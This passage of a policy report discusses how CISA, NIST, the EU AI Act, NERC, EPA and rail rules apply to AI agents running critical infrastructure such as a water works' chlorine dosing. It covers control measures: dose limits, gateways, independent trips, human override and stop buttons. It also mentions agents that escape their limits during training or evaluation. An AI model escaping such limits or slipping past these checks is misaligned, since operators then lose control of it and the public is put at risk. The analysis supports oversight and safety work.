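CISA wants owners to have a fall-back for every AI function. It also wants them to update the plant's existing safety and emergency procedures to cover the new ways an AI can fail, including steps for bypassing or replacing it. Testing should move from simple simulations to realistic equipment outside production, and only then to the live plant.

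The agencies give no numbers for any of this. In their one worked example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and keeps data collection below 80% of its network's capacity. It sets no number for safety, asking only that false alarms be "rare".

### The Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays

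NIST is developing a separate profile for cybersecurity and published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. To the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, the draft adds considerations for securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It also proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome, as Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains. The draft's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents.

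NIST (2026) scheduled a working session for 28 April to discuss changes for the next version. The project, now the *Cyber SI Profile*, has the status "Reviewing Comments".

The control overlays would be more concrete. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts them for one kind of system. For example, the catalogue's control on least privilege already covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users". An overlay for agents could turn this into a specific requirement, perhaps that an agent's token must name the one device it can command. The owner could then show an auditor that the token fails at every other device.

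NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. Only the overlay for predictive AI has a published outline. Once the agent overlays appear, they will matter most to federal bodies, which must follow SP 800-53 and which run dams and transmission lines.

NIST also plans guidance on incidents that involve autonomous agents and is considering adding a part on malfunctions and other unintended actions to its incident-response guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That would fill a gap for the works, whose security procedures cover intruders but not an agent that drains the tank by mistake. The ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA have already issued are instead for developers whose agents escape their limits during training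 or evaluation.

None of these documents binds a private utility, but they can still matter after an accident. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and for plaintiffs who argue that a company was careless. Laws can also refer to voluntary frameworks, as Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 does. It requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that takes account of NIST's framework or a comparable one.

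### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties for high-risk AI systems. These include systems intended for use as safety components in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

It is unclear whether the dosing agent is a safety component under the Act. The definition includes any component whose failure endangers people's health, which seems to cover an agent that could poison a town's water. But a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment and "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water pressure monitoring systems and fire alarm controls in data centres. A vendor could therefore argue that the agent is not a safety component because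 it only runs the process.

The argument is risky because a recital helps courts to interpret a law but can't override its articles, and because the works could function without the agent, as it did before. An owner would have a better case if the equipment made a dangerous dose impossible, because the agent's failure would then endanger nobody. The undersized dosing pump prevents overdoses, but the agent could still order too little chlorine and leave germs alive, so something outside the agent has to enforce a minimum too. Until the European Commission or a court settles the point, a careful owner would treat a dosing agent as high-risk. An agent that only drafts maintenance plans is probably outside the category.

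The Act puts most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name. If the water works builds a dosing agent around a general-purpose model, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though another company trained the model.

A provider has to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The Act ranks ways of reducing risk in the same order as IEC 61508, starting with safer design. It requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the provider has to set both before seeing the results. The system must keep logs automatically and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which the provider has to state in the instructions. People must be able to oversee the system, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and bring it to a safe state with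 a stop button or similar procedure. For the tank, a safe stop should mean that a back-up keeps the pumps running.

The organisation that uses the system must monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people who have the authority to intervene. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days, compared with 15 for most serious incidents. Fines for breaking these duties can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

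For this category, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside inspector. The market authorities can demand the documents later, but they might not read a weak safety case until after an accident.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure category and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. An owner who rushed to install an agent in November 2027 would probably soon lose that exemption, because replacing the model every six months would likely count as a significant change.

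In the meantime, the NIS2 Directive covers the cybersecurity of larger European energy, transport and drinking-water companies, and requires them to give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. The AI Act's infrastructure category does not mention railways. The EU regulates them through separate law, and the AI Act only obliges the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when writing future railway rules.

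### NERC's standards for the American grid

NERC's standards are mandatory for the high-voltage grid, and a utility that breaks one can be fined more than a million dollars a day. They do not cover the local networks that deliver power to houses, which the states regulate. Besides the rules on who may operate the grid, several equipment standards would apply to an agent, although NERC did not write them for agents.

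NERC's cybersecurity rules cover devices whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A computer that runs an agent with authority to open breakers fits that description. If the model runs in a vendor's data centre, the utility would have to show that this shared building meets rules designed for a utility's own control room, which may be impossible. For now, a utility would find it much easier to run such an agent on its own premises.

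*CIP-010-4* requires utilities to record the software and versions on important systems and to authorise every change. They must also test changes to the highest-impact systems before those changes reach production. If a vendor replaced an agent's model without telling the utility, the utility would be in violation.

*PRC-012-2* covers remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined conditions on the grid and respond automatically, for instance by disconnecting a generator when a certain line fails. The regional reliability coordinator reviews the design of a new scheme before the scheme goes into service. Engineers must re-evaluate it at least every five years and test that it works.

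An agent that relieves overloads by switching lines does much the same job. But because it makes its own plans, the conditions it acts on are arguably not predetermined, and it could fall outside the definition. It would then avoid a review that a more predictable program has to pass. A utility shouldn't rely on this gap, and NERC could close it by extending the definition to any software that switches equipment without a person's approval.

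### Water and rail in the United States

American water utilities have no counterpart to NERC. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on what the water may contain. For works that draw on rivers and lakes, the chlorine entering the network may not stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. The maximum of 4 mg/L applies to a running annual average. Eleven months at 2 mg/L and one month at 10 mg/L average 2.7 mg/L, which is within the limit. Regulators have emergency powers for such a case, but the annual limit would not prevent an agent from giving a dangerous dose. The trip at the works acts within minutes and is far stricter than the law.

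People in charge of treatment do need a licence. EPA's 1999 guidelines, which the states follow in their own rules, call for all operating staff who make process decisions that affect public health to be certified, and for a certified operator to be available on every shift. An agent can't hold the certificate. The owners could argue that the certified operator made the decision when she approved the range of doses, but they should ask their state regulator before relying on that argument.

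Water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must also assess their risks every five years, including the security of their automated equipment, and certify the assessment to EPA. A system with 20,000 customers had to certify by 30 June 2026 and must do so again in 2031. An agent installed just after the 2026 deadline could make about 365,000 dose changes before the next one. In 2023 EPA tried to add cybersecurity to the states' regular inspections, but three states and the water industry challenged this in court, and EPA withdrew it the same year.

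The Federal Railroad Administration has a rule that would suit AI well because it sets a definite safety test without prescribing the technology. A railway that introduces a new computer-based signalling or train control product must show, with a high degree of confidence, that the risk will not exceed that of the system it replaces. The rule probably would not cover an agent that only plans routes, with a conventional interlocking checking each one. Since 2022, the Transportation Security Administration has issued cybersecurity directives that require major railways to separate their networks, so that trains can keep running safely if an intruder takes over the office computers.

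### Requirements and evidence

The table pairs each main requirement with a design for the water works, or for a grid or railway if the requirement applies only to those. None of the sources prescribes these designs, and others are possible.

| Requirement | Source | Legal force | Design that would satisfy it | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models make no safety decisions | CISA | Voluntary | Engineers set the dose range, and the trip has its own meter and no AI | The trip's wiring diagram and a list of everything that can change its program |
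| Limited control without a person | CISA | Voluntary | The agent sets doses from 1.5 to 2.5 mg/L, and muddy water triggers approval by an operator | The gateway's settings, and its log from the last storm |
| No standing connection into OT | CISA | Voluntary | Readings leave by a one-way link, and commands enter only through the gateway | A failed attempt to send a command with an expired token |
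| Deterministic behaviour | Sheh and Stanley | None, since it is a topic for a future profile | An action check with fixed rules | A month of logged orders, run again with identical verdicts |
| Graceful degradation | Sheh and Stanley; CISA | None or voluntary | Back-up logic in the pumps' own controller | Drill records, with the lowest tank level reached |
| Tests against thresholds chosen in advance | EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 if the agent is high-risk | A stated maximum rate of dangerous orders, with tests repeated for each version | The dated threshold and all the results, including failures |
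| Human override, and a stop that ends in a safe state | EU AI Act | As above | A button that blocks the agent at the gateway and starts the back-up | A timed test, carried out without warning |
| Automatic logs | EU AI Act | As above | Entries with the agent's version, readings, order and the gateway's verdict | Ten doses picked at random and traced back to their readings |
| Authorised changes | NERC's *CIP-010-4* | Binding on important grid systems | A fixed model version that only the utility can replace | The recorded version compared with the one running |
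| Certified staff decide on treatment | State rules based on EPA's guidelines | Binding in the United States | A certified operator on each shift, who signs the dose range | Certificates, rotas and signed ranges |
| No more risk than the old system | Federal Railroad Administration | Binding for new train control | A conventional interlocking that can refuse every order | A risk comparison with the old system |

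An auditor should give more weight to a test than to a policy document, because a written rule that the agent can't reach the trip shows only what the owners intended. A failed attempt to reach the trip from the agent's network shows how the equipment behaved that day.

A draft NIST method might help with the tests themselves. It lets an organisation build its own evaluation in four stages instead of relying on a general benchmark, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The comment period ended on 6 October.

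### Vague principles and flexible ones

An obvious complaint about the voluntary documents is that almost any owner can claim to follow them. Suppose one waterworks installs a trip with its own meter and tests it every three months, while another only writes "never exceed 4 mg/L" in the agent's prompt. Both could claim to have limited active control and embedded a failsafe, and nobody inspects either claim. Voluntary security advice has a poor record in this sector, where attackers recently found water systems on the open internet with default passwords.

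Vague wording also creates a risk for the owner. If a court uses a NIST profile after an accident to decide what a careful company would have done, it will interpret words such as "graceful" knowing what went wrong. A numerical requirement would give the owner a definite standard to meet beforehand.

One argument for flexible rules is that infrastructure systems run at very different speeds. A protective relay has milliseconds to act and the operator of a water tank has hours, so a single maximum response time would be too long to protect the relay or too short for the operator to meet. A fixed rule can also go out of date before it takes effect. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but its duties for infrastructure will begin more than three years later and will apply to agents that few legislators had in mind. Detailed rules are also expensive for small utilities. The United States has about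 50,000 community water systems, and most of them serve fewer than 3,300 people. A utility that small, given a dozen pages of security controls, might do nothing or buy whatever product came with a certificate.

These arguments show that a regulator shouldn't set one number for everybody, but they don't justify letting owners go without one. IEC 61511 lets each plant decide how much risk it will tolerate, but the plant must then work out how reliable its trip has to be and keep testing it. The EU AI Act makes providers choose their thresholds before they test, and the American rail rule compares the new system with the old one. All three approaches can work for both a relay and a water tank, and all three set requirements that an owner can fail to meet.

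Owners may choose their own numbers badly, and a small works may not know whether one dangerous order in 100,000 is strict or careless. Someone with expertise in the sector has to publish reasonable starting values and review the results. NERC could do this for the grid. A bill introduced in Congress in 2024 would have created a similar body for water, with utilities helping to write the rules and EPA approving them.

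NIST could do part of this work without any new law. Sheh and Stanley promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps", and a profile can provide them without setting one threshold for every owner. In the profile, NIST could ask each owner to state which actions of the agent would be dangerous, how often the owner will tolerate them, which device stops them when the agent is wrong, and when someone last tested that device.
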